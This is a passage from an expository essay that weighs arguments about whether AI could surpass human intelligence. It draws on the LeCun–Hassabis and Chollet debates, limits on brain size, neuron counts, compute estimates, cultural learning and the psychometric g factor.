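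Yudkowsky replies to the octopus argument that people have walked on the Moon, although nobody's ancestors evolved there. On exceptional IQs, he repeats that human brains are nearly alike, so the differences between people tell us little about what a very different brain could do. If people with exceptional IQs showed the limits of intelligence, then the cleverest chimpanzees, who don't build rockets, would have shown that humans couldn't do much better than chimpanzees. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games and surpassed the best human players after three days of playing against itself.

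These replies seem to refute the claim that superhuman intelligence is impossible. They are less useful for estimating how quickly a better brain would get results. Chollet expected other parts of the system, such as experiments and communication, to slow it down. Yudkowsky accepts that any learner needs some experience but argues that this doesn't mean it needs a lot.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute became public again in December 2025, when LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general because people can't conceive of the problems they would fail at. As evidence, he said that people are terrible at chess compared with machines because they don't have enough memory to explore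 the tree of possible moves.

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that human brains and foundation models (large models trained on broad data, including language models) are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. On this view, brains and foundation models could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

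Counting shows that LeCun is right about universality. An 8 × 8 grid of black and white squares can form 2⁶⁴ pictures, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A yes-or-no question about these pictures amounts to a list of answers, one per picture, so a typical question takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ bits to store. At the ten bits per connection assumed earlier, a brain holds about 10¹⁵ bits, so it has room for only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible questions about even these tiny pictures.

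However, almost all of those questions are arbitrary lists that nobody would want to learn. The questions people ask, such as whether the picture is symmetrical or contains a closed loop, have short descriptions. The same limit applies to every machine, because a typical question about a 20 × 20 grid would take more bits to specify than the observable universe has atoms. If failing this test makes people specialised, then nothing anyone could build will be general, and the word "general" doesn't help us compare people with AI systems.

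The Turing machine argument, by contrast, sets the bar for generality too low. Many very simple systems can run any program if they have enough time and memory, including some that nobody would call intelligent. They also need a way to find the right program, and a brute-force approximation of AIXI might take far longer than the lifetime of the stars to do so. Hassabis surely didn't mean that brains are general only in this sense, since he was impressed by what people have achieved with the time and memory they have.

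### The case for specialisation

LeCun and three co-authors made a fuller case in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people define generality by what humans can do and so conclude that humans are general. They say Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, because a program that easily beats him isn't hard to write. In reply to Hassabis, they argue that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, limits on memory, time and attention confine people to a tiny fraction of possible problems.

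Carlsen's weakness at chess compared with machines is better evidence about how far ability can exceed the human level than about whether human intelligence is general. People can learn chess, Portuguese, plumbing and contract law, and a machine that plays better chess doesn't narrow that range.

Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialised AI systems to outperform general ones, partly because resources are finite. They argue that a system that divides its energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. But nobody needs a system to do infinitely many tasks, and useful tasks overlap. A student who learns calculus can use it in physics, economics and engineering without relearning it for each subject.

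The second reason is negative transfer, which happens when training on one task makes a model worse at another. Suppose two tasks share a single weight, and one works best when it is 0 and the other when it is 1. Training on both might leave the weight at 0.5, which suits neither. If both tasks worked best at 0.8, training on one would help with the other. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on one task can either help or hurt another. They still expect an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry to be worse at proteins than a specialist, unless it develops specialised internal parts. They note that some large models already use different subsets of their weights for different inputs.

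That exception weakens the case against general intelligence a lot, because a system made of specialised parts can still be general in what it can do. A system with one part for proteins and another for laundry can do both jobs, and its owner has no reason to care that the two parts use different weights.

The paper includes a table of AGI definitions that the authors think fail. They consider Legg and Hutter's measure infeasible because no finite system could do well in all computable environments. They call Hassabis's definition, a system that can do nearly any cognitive task humans can, inconsistent because it covers only human abilities and leaves out physical tasks. OpenAI's definition, which concerns outperforming people at most economically valuable work, is supposedly impossible to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing. (The table lists this definition twice, once attributed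 to Morris and colleagues, and gives it a different flaw each time.)

The charge of inconsistency holds only if "general" means "universal", and people don't normally use the word that way. A general hospital, for example, doesn't treat every disease. Writers on AI have mostly used "general" in contrast to "narrow". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil's description of narrow AI as systems that perform "particular functions", and Bostrom's examples of narrow superhuman ability, such as bats' use of sonar. The charge of infeasibility is fairer when applied to Legg and Hutter's measure as a target for engineers, although they proposed it as a scale and didn't claim that anything could score perfectly.

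### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. A system with this intelligence could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They think a checklist of skills would never end, and that comparisons with human performance limit researchers' ambitions.

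LeCun and his co-authors deny both that intelligence is general and that human ability is a ceiling. The system he proposes would be more general than any person under the definition used here, which includes the tasks a system can learn as well as those it can already do. If it learned most of what it could, it would be a superintelligence. Denying that intelligence is general therefore doesn't mean he expects AI to remain a set of modest tools. He has separate reasons for not fearing such a system. For example, he argues that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate.

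Learning speed is also hard to measure fairly. A system that already knows Spanish will learn Portuguese quickly, but that reflects its head start more than its intelligence. The paper also doesn't specify which tasks count as useful, and the ranking of two systems could depend on that choice.

### Chollet's measure

Chollet's definition deals with the head start explicitly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) measures skill-acquisition efficiency relative to what a system knew to begin with (its priors) and how much experience it needed. Leaving out some details, the formula is

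$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{value} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Value is how much we care about the task. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples don't reveal. It is zero if the simplest way to handle the training examples also works on the test, and close to one if the test is almost entirely new. Priors and experience are also shares of the information in the solution, and experience counts only information that was new to the system and relevant to the task.

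Suppose that two systems reach the same standard at a card game, each with a value of 1 and priors of 0.1 (all numbers here are invented). The first saw a few games, giving it an experience of 0.4 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, so it scores 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The second practised nearly every situation it would later meet, giving it an experience of 0.9 and a difficulty of 0.2, so it scores 0.2/1.0 = 0.2. The first is six times as intelligent by this measure, although they play equally well. As with universal intelligence, no one can calculate the real numbers exactly, so Chollet's ARC puzzles are a practical substitute.

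Chollet's view of generality falls between LeCun's and Hassabis's. He calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense" and gives examples of its limits. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map but bad at finding a long one. They can fit shapes together in two dimensions, find it much harder in three, and can hardly do it at all in four. Even so, he thinks "general" can be a useful word, as "fitness" is in sport. An athlete can be fit for a wide range of physical tasks even though the human body is suited only to conditions on Earth. In 2019 he also saw no reason in principle to treat human intelligence as an upper bound, though he later came to think it is near the optimum.

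ARC Prize, the organisation that runs competitions based on Chollet's puzzles, defines AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans. By this definition, a system that outperformed people at every job would not qualify if it needed a thousand times as much practice to learn those jobs. *On a measure of intelligence* accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of efficient learning. Learning efficiency helps to predict how a system will handle a situation that its training didn't cover. But whether it could take someone's job or break into their bank depends mainly on what it can do now, however long it took to learn.

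### Kelly's argument from many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, has a different objection. In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Squirrels can remember where several thousand acorns are, which people can't, and calculators are better at arithmetic. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. He expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind, each better than people at some things but none better at everything.

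We can say that one mind is better than another without a single ranking of all minds, which would have to be partly arbitrary. If one translator is faster, cheaper and more accurate than another in every language they both know, she is the better translator, whatever weight we put on speed or accuracy. When the results are mixed, the purpose often settles which dimensions matter. Squirrels are better than people at remembering where acorns are buried, but this doesn't help them stop people from cutting down a forest.

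How often one mind beats another on every relevant ability depends on how the abilities are related. If ten abilities were independent and two minds were evenly matched on each, the chance that a particular mind would win on all ten would be 1 in 1,024. Winning on all ten becomes much more likely if the abilities tend to rise together or if one mind has vastly more resources. Kelly's argument works only if abilities are largely independent or trade off against each other, and the fact that there are many of them doesn't show that.

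He does argue for trade-offs, citing the engineering principle that a multi-purpose tool can't outperform specialised ones. This is a good rule when the tools have the same budget and come from the same period. But a modern phone takes better pictures than a typical 1995 digital camera, navigates better than a 1995 satellite receiver, and calculates faster than a 1995 desktop computer. Similarly, a general AI system with a large data centre could outperform human specialists, whose brains each run on 20 watts, even if a specialised system of the same size would be better still.

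Kelly also asks why humans can't already be at the maximum, since temperature, speed and every other physical quantity seem to be finite. But a finite limit can be far away. For humans to be at the maximum, the limit would have to be at human level on every dimension that matters, and machines already beat humans at chess and arithmetic. Kelly admits that he could be wrong, and that someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence.

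### Which part of the dispute is empirical

Much of the argument is about the word "general". LeCun and Hassabis both accept that human brains are finite, that evolution shaped them for particular problems, and that people can still learn chess and build aircraft. Hassabis calls human intelligence general because it covers a wide range of problems, while LeCun calls it specialised because that range is tiny compared with all possible problems. No experiment could show which of them is right, and someone who preferred the term "very broad intelligence" could agree with both.

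The empirical question is how much training one system needs to learn many useful tasks. Suppose we train a separate specialist for each of 1,000 tasks, and each needs one unit of training, for a total of 1,000 units. If 90% of what each specialist learns is common to all the tasks, a single system could learn the common part once with 0.9 units and the remaining parts with 100, about a tenth of the total. If only 10% is common, the single system would need about 900 units, and there would be little reason to build it. If learning some tasks interfered enough with learning others, which is called negative transfer, it would need more than 1,000.

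Which of these cases is closest to the truth depends on how much useful tasks in this world have in common, which the No Free Lunch theorem can't establish. The overlap could also differ between kinds of task. Perhaps learning mathematics helps a lot with programming but hardly at all with folding laundry. Researchers can measure this by giving specialists and generalists the same training budget and comparing their results. Brains and human test scores provide less direct evidence.

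## Evidence from brains and evolution

The human brain can learn surgery, contract law and plumbing, a far wider range of skills than any other animal's brain can learn. It is our best example of a single system with such broad abilities, so whatever keeps it from getting much better might also limit machines. Biologists know a fair amount about these obstacles, most of which come from the biological parts available to evolution.

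### What limits a brain

An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, or closer to 15 according to Hofman's *Evolution of the human brain* (2014). That is a lot of energy for an animal. *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 Scientific American article by the science writer Douglas Fox, notes that the brain makes up 2% of a person's weight but uses 20% of the calories they burn at rest, and about 65% in a newborn. The newborn's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Hofman doubts that either energy or birth limits brain size, though, because brains do much of their growing after birth, and a stronger circulation could supply more energy and remove more heat. He cites an estimate that energy and heat alone would allow a brain at least ten times the present size.

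Wiring is a bigger problem, because if every unit in a brain had its own fibre to every other unit, ten units would need 90 fibres and a hundred would need 9,900. Real brains connect each unit to only a small fraction of the rest. Hofman estimates that each module of the human cortex (the folded outer layer, central to reasoning and language) connects to about a thousand others. A signal can therefore get from one module to another in about two steps on average, since a thousand modules with a thousand connections each can reach up to a million.

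Even so, wiring takes up a larger share of the space in larger primate brains. White matter, the long-distance fibres, fills 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a person's. In Hofman's model, it would fill about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, roughly twice the human volume.

Longer fibres also cause longer delays. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to travel the 15 centimetres from the front of the brain to the back. Light in an optical fibre travels at about 200 million metres a second, two million times faster, and covers the same distance in 0.75 nanoseconds. A computer could be 300 kilometres wide and still send a signal from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does. Most fibres in the brain are much slower than 100 metres a second. Thicker fibres are faster, but doubling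 a fibre's width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40%.

Energy also limits how often neurons can fire. Hofman cites an estimate that the cortex can sustain an average of about seven signals per second in each fibre, while a computer chip's clock ticks billions of times per second.

### The case that brains are near their best size

Evolution can't save space by making the fibres ever thinner, because very thin fibres send false signals. Neurons produce their signals with ion channels, protein valves that heat can open at random. In a thick fibre with many channels, one accidental opening hardly matters. But the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that in a fibre 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single channel can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest fibres probably send about six false signals a second already, and slightly thinner ones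 would send more than a hundred. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often, but they would take more energy to open.

Enlarging a brain slows it down, and making its wiring finer adds noise. Hofman concludes that processing capacity would peak at a brain volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the human volume, and that evolution has nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. He also cites a 1995 model by Peter Cochrane and colleagues, in which the human brain falls 20–30% short of the best possible performance and a brain of about twice the volume would reach it. In the Scientific American article, the biologist Gerhard Roth argues that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains, but their circuits for vision, smell and navigation share the same basic arrangement, which suggests that the design has little room left for improvement.

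This is the strongest biological case for a ceiling near human level, but where the peak lies is very uncertain. Hofman's model leaves the most room for the parts of the brain beneath the cortex at a brain size of 3,500 cubic centimetres. He takes that room as a sign of the brain's capacity to integrate information, but nobody has measured how well such a brain would think, and no living primate has one even half that big. Laughlin himself expects diminishing returns rather than a hard limit.

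Hofman also assumes that the brain's design stays the same, but evolution has changed it before. In rodents, neurons get larger as the brain grows, so a brain with twice the mass has only about 60% more neurons. In primates, neurons stay small, so a brain with twice the mass has about twice as many. A human brain holds roughly 100 billion neurons and weighs 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent brain with that many would weigh 45 kilograms. A biologist who knew only about rodents could have worked out that no practical rodent brain would match a human one, but would have been wrong to apply that limit to all brains.

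### Counting neurons

If packing matters this much, the number of neurons should predict intelligence better than brain size does. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues have tested this by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform suspension, staining the cell nuclei and counting them in small samples. The table combines their results from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) and *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025).

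| Species | Brain mass | All neurons | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1.4 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |

People have by far the most neurons in the cortex, about twice as many as gorillas and orangutans. Almost all of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, perhaps because controlling a trunk takes a lot of computation.

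This explanation of human abilities is less convincing than it looks because the hypothesis changed to fit the data. Before the elephant count, Herculano-Houzel had proposed that the total number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum was the best guide to a species' intelligence. By that standard, elephants should be far more intelligent than people, so the explanation now relies on the cortex alone.

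The whale figures are also in dispute. An earlier team, which counted cells in a sample of thin slices, had estimated 12.8 billion cortical neurons for the minke whale, four times the new figure. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) used a similar method in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* and estimated that the pilot whale has over 37 billion, more than any other mammal studied, including humans. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suspect that the earlier teams sampled too little tissue, but their own figure comes from half the brain of one whale. Neuron counts can't be the whole explanation, since *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that they vary by 100% or more between people.

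Neuron counts show fairly clearly that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger. It has the mass and proportions that *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* predicts for a primate with that many neurons. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that a larger and slightly improved version of the same hardware was enough to open a huge gap between people and other apes. If so, it would be odd if the returns to further increases stopped exactly at human size. But how much of the gap comes from better brains is disputed, because people have also had thousands of years of shared learning.

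### What carries over to machines

Computers face versions of the same trade-offs. Large AI systems use much of their time and energy moving data between chips, and very small transistors are unreliable for a similar reason to thin nerve fibres. When the Scientific American article came out, the smallest commercial transistors were 22 nanometres across, and Fox expected the random presence or absence of a single boron atom to make transistors behave unpredictably at about 10 nanometres. Chipmakers have since moved to transistors with a different shape that need few or no such atoms in the critical part. Evolution can't replace a basic component in this way, because every intermediate organism has to survive and reproduce.

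Like brains, machines should get diminishing returns as they get bigger, but the numbers for brains don't apply to them. Signal speed, fibre width, skull volume and food supply determine where a brain's performance peaks, and a data centre has none of those limits.

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the answer. The method he trusts most adds up the brain's activity. It assumes that a brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, that each carries a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, and that modelling a signal's effect takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations. The low figures multiply to 10¹³ operations a second and the high ones to 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%.

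That range is too wide to show whether brains are more efficient than chips. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on up to 700 watts. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵, it is 35 times as efficient as the chip. At 10¹⁷ it is 3,500 times as efficient, and at 10¹³ the chip is about three times as efficient as the brain. But even if a brain does 10²¹, matching it would take only a million of these chips, which would draw 0.7 gigawatts before cooling.

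A lack of raw computing power therefore doesn't seem to put human performance out of a machine's reach, but computing power alone isn't sufficient. Carlsmith stresses that the machine would also need enough memory, fast enough access to it, and the right software, which may be very hard to create. Training a system also takes far more computation than running it. One image classifier he mentions needed about ten billion operations to label a picture and a billion times as many to train. His figures are estimates of how much computation would be enough, and a method unlike the brain's might need much less.

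Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems, all of which grow with more computing power:

- Input and output speed. A language model can take in several books in seconds.
- Processing speed. More or faster chips can shorten a chain of reasoning or explore many lines of thought at once.
- Memory. A machine can hold far more in working memory than a person can, and current models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
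- Moving between computers. A system can switch to faster or more efficient hardware, perhaps while it is running.
- Exact copying. Besides multiplying a system, this lets an operator restore it from a backup.
- Sharing experience. Copies can exchange records of what happened to them, or even combine the changes that learning made to their weights.

Most of these advantages let a machine run faster or in more copies, which contributes to what Bostrom calls speed and collective superintelligence. Memory is the one most likely to let a machine have thoughts that no person could have. Sharing experience has limits, because a record of someone else's decisions doesn't always show what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

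Genewein and colleagues add two caveats. The first is that analogue hardware, which computes with continuous physical quantities as neurons partly do, could in principle be more energy-efficient. The second comes from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little. Speech conveys roughly 40 bits a second. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain does about 25 trillion operations for every bit spoken, while an equally fast chip with a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection does 2,500 for every bit sent. A machine might therefore never need to compress what it knows into a few ideas, as people must.

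It's not clear how much this matters. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up many human abstractions, though Genewein and colleagues don't know whether that will be enough. Engineers could also restrict a machine's bandwidth if a bottleneck turned out to be useful, but no one can remove the bottleneck from a person. Overall, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems working together.

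### Whether humans were merely the first

Bostrom has a different reason for thinking that human intelligence is far below the ceiling. In a passage from his 2014 book, reproduced in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, he calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He says people filled that niche because they got there first, not because they were the best possible species for it.

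Our ancestors' brains grew over millions of years, whereas farming, writing and industry all arose in the last 12,000 years or so, about 500 generations. That left little time for the brain to evolve further. If intelligence rises slowly and civilisation follows quickly once a species is capable of it, the first species to build a civilisation will be only just intelligent enough to do so.

This is a good reason to doubt that evolution perfected people for science or engineering, but "stupidest possible" is an overstatement. Human brains had reached about their present size at least 200,000 years before anyone farmed. People may have been intelligent enough for most of that time but lacked something else, such as a stable climate, larger populations or accumulated know-how. If so, they could be well above the minimum. The argument also can't be used to estimate how far above people the maximum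 is.

*How Smart Are Humans?* sets out, and then questions, a related argument based on the gap between people and other animals. People send things into space and animals don't, so the range of possible intelligence must be wide, and it would be surprising if people were at the top. Being the most intelligent known species is no evidence that they are, because whichever species first asks about the limits of intelligence will probably be the most intelligent one it knows, whether the limit is just above it or far above it.

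The human lineage proves that a general learner can run on 20 watts and that evolution can produce one without foresight. It provides only limited evidence about the best possible mind, because evolution has used only one basic technology, the neuron. Other lineages add a little more evidence. Bird brains are much smaller and lighter than mammal brains and have a different structure, but *Biology, geometry and information* notes that they are capable of comparable intelligence. This suggests intelligence doesn't depend on the particular layout of the mammalian cortex.

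### Culture and the individual brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks individual brains get too much credit for human success. People inherit tools, techniques and ideas that no one could have invented alone, improve them a little, and pass them on. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) similarly ties human achievement to the enormous communities of knowledge that language, especially writing, made possible.

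If Henrich is right, larger and better-connected populations should have better technology even when their brains are the same. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) reports his evidence from the Pacific, where larger and more populous islands had more sophisticated tools. In Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd's 2010 comparison of ten island societies, Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds of tool for fishing and gathering seafood, while Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds. Ten societies is a small sample, and some didn't fit the pattern. The gains also diminished, since Hawaii had about 250 times as many people as Malekula but only five or six times as many kinds of tool.

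Experiments with apes support the same conclusion. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tests about space, quantities and cause and effect, but were much better at learning a solution by watching someone else. Human adults would beat chimpanzees on all of these tests, but they have had many years of help from other people.

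Bostrom (2009) takes the opposite view in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book of the same name. He argues that brains are also responsible for social organisation and accumulated knowledge, and that brainpower may be the main limit on the pace of progress. He has a point, because it takes an unusual brain to absorb a culture. Chimpanzees raised in human homes never learned to read or do algebra. But populations with the same brains can have stone tools or satellites, so brains alone don't explain what people can do.

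The culture argument makes human history weaker evidence that a lone machine could be very capable. If part of the gap between people and chimpanzees comes from accumulated knowledge, a brain somewhat better than a human one wouldn't necessarily produce another gap of the same size. A machine would also have to outperform companies and research fields, not just the best individual. *What Makes Us Smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) credits political, legal and scientific institutions with turning "mindless mobs into wise crowds".

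But none of this makes a ceiling at human level more likely. A language model starts with a large part of humanity's written knowledge, and its copies can share what they learn without putting it into words. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the cultural evolution of AI systems would eventually be much faster than ours. If culture made people powerful, a machine that is better at cultural learning should worry us at least as much as one that is more intelligent on its own.

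### Differences between people

Yudkowsky's drawing of the village idiot beside Einstein has often led people to expect that AI will cross the human range of intelligence almost at once. The argument is that because the two brains are nearly identical, a machine that matches the village idiot should need only a small improvement to match Einstein.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects this inference. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, although some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. Someone building a car from scratch might notice the similarity and expect that once their car reaches two miles an hour, it will soon catch up with the fastest. But a slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix, while the builder's car lacks the whole design and could take two centuries to improve. Similarly,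 the most intelligent people may share the same design as everyone else but have fewer faults.

Grace suggests that many of the faults could be harmful mutations. New ones appear in every generation and natural selection removes them slowly, so people would differ in intelligence even if the basic design were hard to improve. Genetic studies give the idea some support. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, a study of 485,930 adults, found eight genes in which rare variants have large effects on cognitive function. According to *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, variants that disable a gene tend to reduce intelligence scores more when natural selection protects that gene more strongly. Neither result shows that such mutations cause most of the differences in intelligence between people.

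The human range also looks wide when we measure what people achieve. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study in which the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. Chess programs took about forty years to improve from a rating of 1300, that of a weak club player, to the world champion's 2800, and Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. These examples are mostly board games, and all predate large language models. The times also depended on how fast computers improved and how much effort people put in, so they aren't a fixed property of the range. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) found the record hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's drawing, though it also considered the drawing forceful.

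Grace's argument is about how quickly AI will cross the human range, and she still thinks AI far beyond human abilities is likely. If she is right about mutations, even human biology allows for more intelligence than any living person has, because everyone carries harmful mutations. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, describes his idea of genetic "spell-checking", which would remove such mutations from an embryo. Nobody knows how intelligent the resulting person would be.

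### Specialised modules and general-purpose networks

Biologists also disagree about whether the human mind is general. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, compared the mind to a Swiss army knife. They argued that evolution gave people many specialised mechanisms, or modules, for problems their ancestors faced repeatedly, such as choosing a mate, avoiding predators and detecting cheats.

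Their best-known evidence comes from a card puzzle. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule, but usually fewer than a quarter of people get it right. When the cards instead represent four drinkers, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, about three-quarters of people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same. Cosmides found similar results with invented rules from unfamiliar cultures, and concluded that people have a module for catching those who take a benefit without meeting the conditions for it.

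Critics found that people also do well with rules that have nothing to do with cheating, such as one that requires rubber gloves for clearing up blood. Cosmides and Tooby attributed this to a separate module for hazards. That may be true, but a theory that can add a module for each new result is hard to test. People do reason better about some subjects than others in this puzzle, but learning could also explain that. Some people also solve the abstract version, so they must have some way to reason about cards and letters, which their ancestors never saw.

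The neuroscientist John Duncan and others found a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes, which he calls the multiple-demand network, that become more active when almost any task gets harder. In a 2013 brain-scanning study by Duncan, Evelina Fedorenko and Nancy Kanwisher, these regions responded to difficulty in tasks as different as arithmetic, remembering locations and ignoring misleading words. Scans can't show that the same neurons are active in each task, but brain injuries provide separate evidence. In a 2018 study of 80 patients by Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, people with more damage to this network had lost more of their ability to solve unfamiliar problems, whereas damage to the language regions didn't predict this loss.

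The brain seems to have both highly specialised parts, such as the language regions, and more general ones, such as the multiple-demand network, which contributes to many kinds of task. Even a specialised area may not have evolved for its function. Adults who can read have a patch of cortex that responds strongly to written words, in nearly the same place in each person. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so the patch must get this role through learning.

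Brains may also have specialised areas more because of limits on wiring than because intelligence requires them. Larger brains have more of these areas, and the neurobiologist Mark Changizi explains in the Scientific American article that grouping neurons with similar jobs reduces the number of long fibres a brain needs. A computer can move information between distant parts much faster than a brain can, so it might need fewer specialised areas to do equally varied work.

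## Evidence from test scores: one general ability or many

Test scores can show whether people who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, which brain scans of the regions a task activates cannot. Psychologists have used test scores to study this for over a century, and AI researchers now apply the same statistical methods to language models. Kelly's argument that no mind will be better than people at everything is much weaker if abilities tend to rise together.

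### The general factor in people

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the psychologist Charles Spearman tested how small a difference village schoolchildren could detect with each of three senses, and compared the results with three people's ratings of the children's intelligence. All nine correlations were positive. They averaged 0.38, and the lowest was 0.25. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means neither helps predict the other.) Spearman estimated that the average would have been about 0.54 without measurement error.

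Scores on modern tests of abilities such as vocabulary, memory and spatial reasoning correlate with one another at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average (Ilić and Gignac, 2024, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*). With a correlation of 0.5, someone who is above average on one test has about a two-in-three chance of being above average on another. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold.

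Factor analysis summarises such a pattern with a small number of dimensions. A simple relative of it, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person. Suppose that three tests all correlate at 0.5, and rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1 and the total is 3. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, so by symmetry each weight is 1/√3. The variance of the weighted sum is then

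$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1 + 1 + 1 + 6 \times 0.5) = 2$$

The first component therefore has two thirds of the total variance. The other two components have a sixth each.

These percentages depend on the number of tests and the method. The first component would account for only 55% of the variance in ten tests that all correlate at 0.5, but it would still account for 33% in three unrelated tests. Factor analysis proper allows each test some variance of its own, so it would attribute 50% of the variance in the earlier three-test example to the general factor.

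*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that the general factor, or g, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's test scores and helps to predict school results, income and health. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a finding that the general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, so g isn't specific to one IQ test. But g leaves much of the variance unexplained, and some of the remainder forms narrower clusters. The standard model, named Cattell–Horn–Carroll after three psychologists, has g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and many specific skills at the bottom.

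### Three explanations for the same correlations

Spearman explained the correlations between test scores by proposing that everyone has some amount of a single underlying ability, which he thought of as mental energy. If this ability accounts for half of the variance in each of three tests, and the other half is specific to each test, any two of the tests will correlate at 0.5.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without a general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test score is the sum of 50 of them. If any two tests share 25 abilities, half of what each test measures is also measured by the other, and the correlation is again 0.5. On this view, g reflects how much the tests overlap.

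Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2006, mutualism, in which abilities help each other to grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, and better reasoning helps the child to work out what new words mean. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, describe the model, which they adapted from equations for animal populations:

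$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\frac{x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

Here x is the level of an ability, a is its growth rate, K is the level it would reach without help from other abilities, and M is how much another ability helps it. K depends on genes and environment. Growth stops when each ability equals its own K plus the help it gets from the others.

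Suppose there are three abilities, their Ks are unrelated, and every M is 0.2. If two children are identical except that one's K for vocabulary is 3.6 points higher, that child will end up 4 points ahead in vocabulary and 1 point ahead in each of the other two abilities. Across many children, these small spillovers make every pair of abilities correlate at exactly 0.5.

All three explanations therefore predict the same correlations and the same first component, so we couldn't tell which one is right from any sample of scores, however large. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a mutualism model with equal interactions always implies the same pattern as some one-factor model, so the match doesn't depend only on the numbers chosen here.

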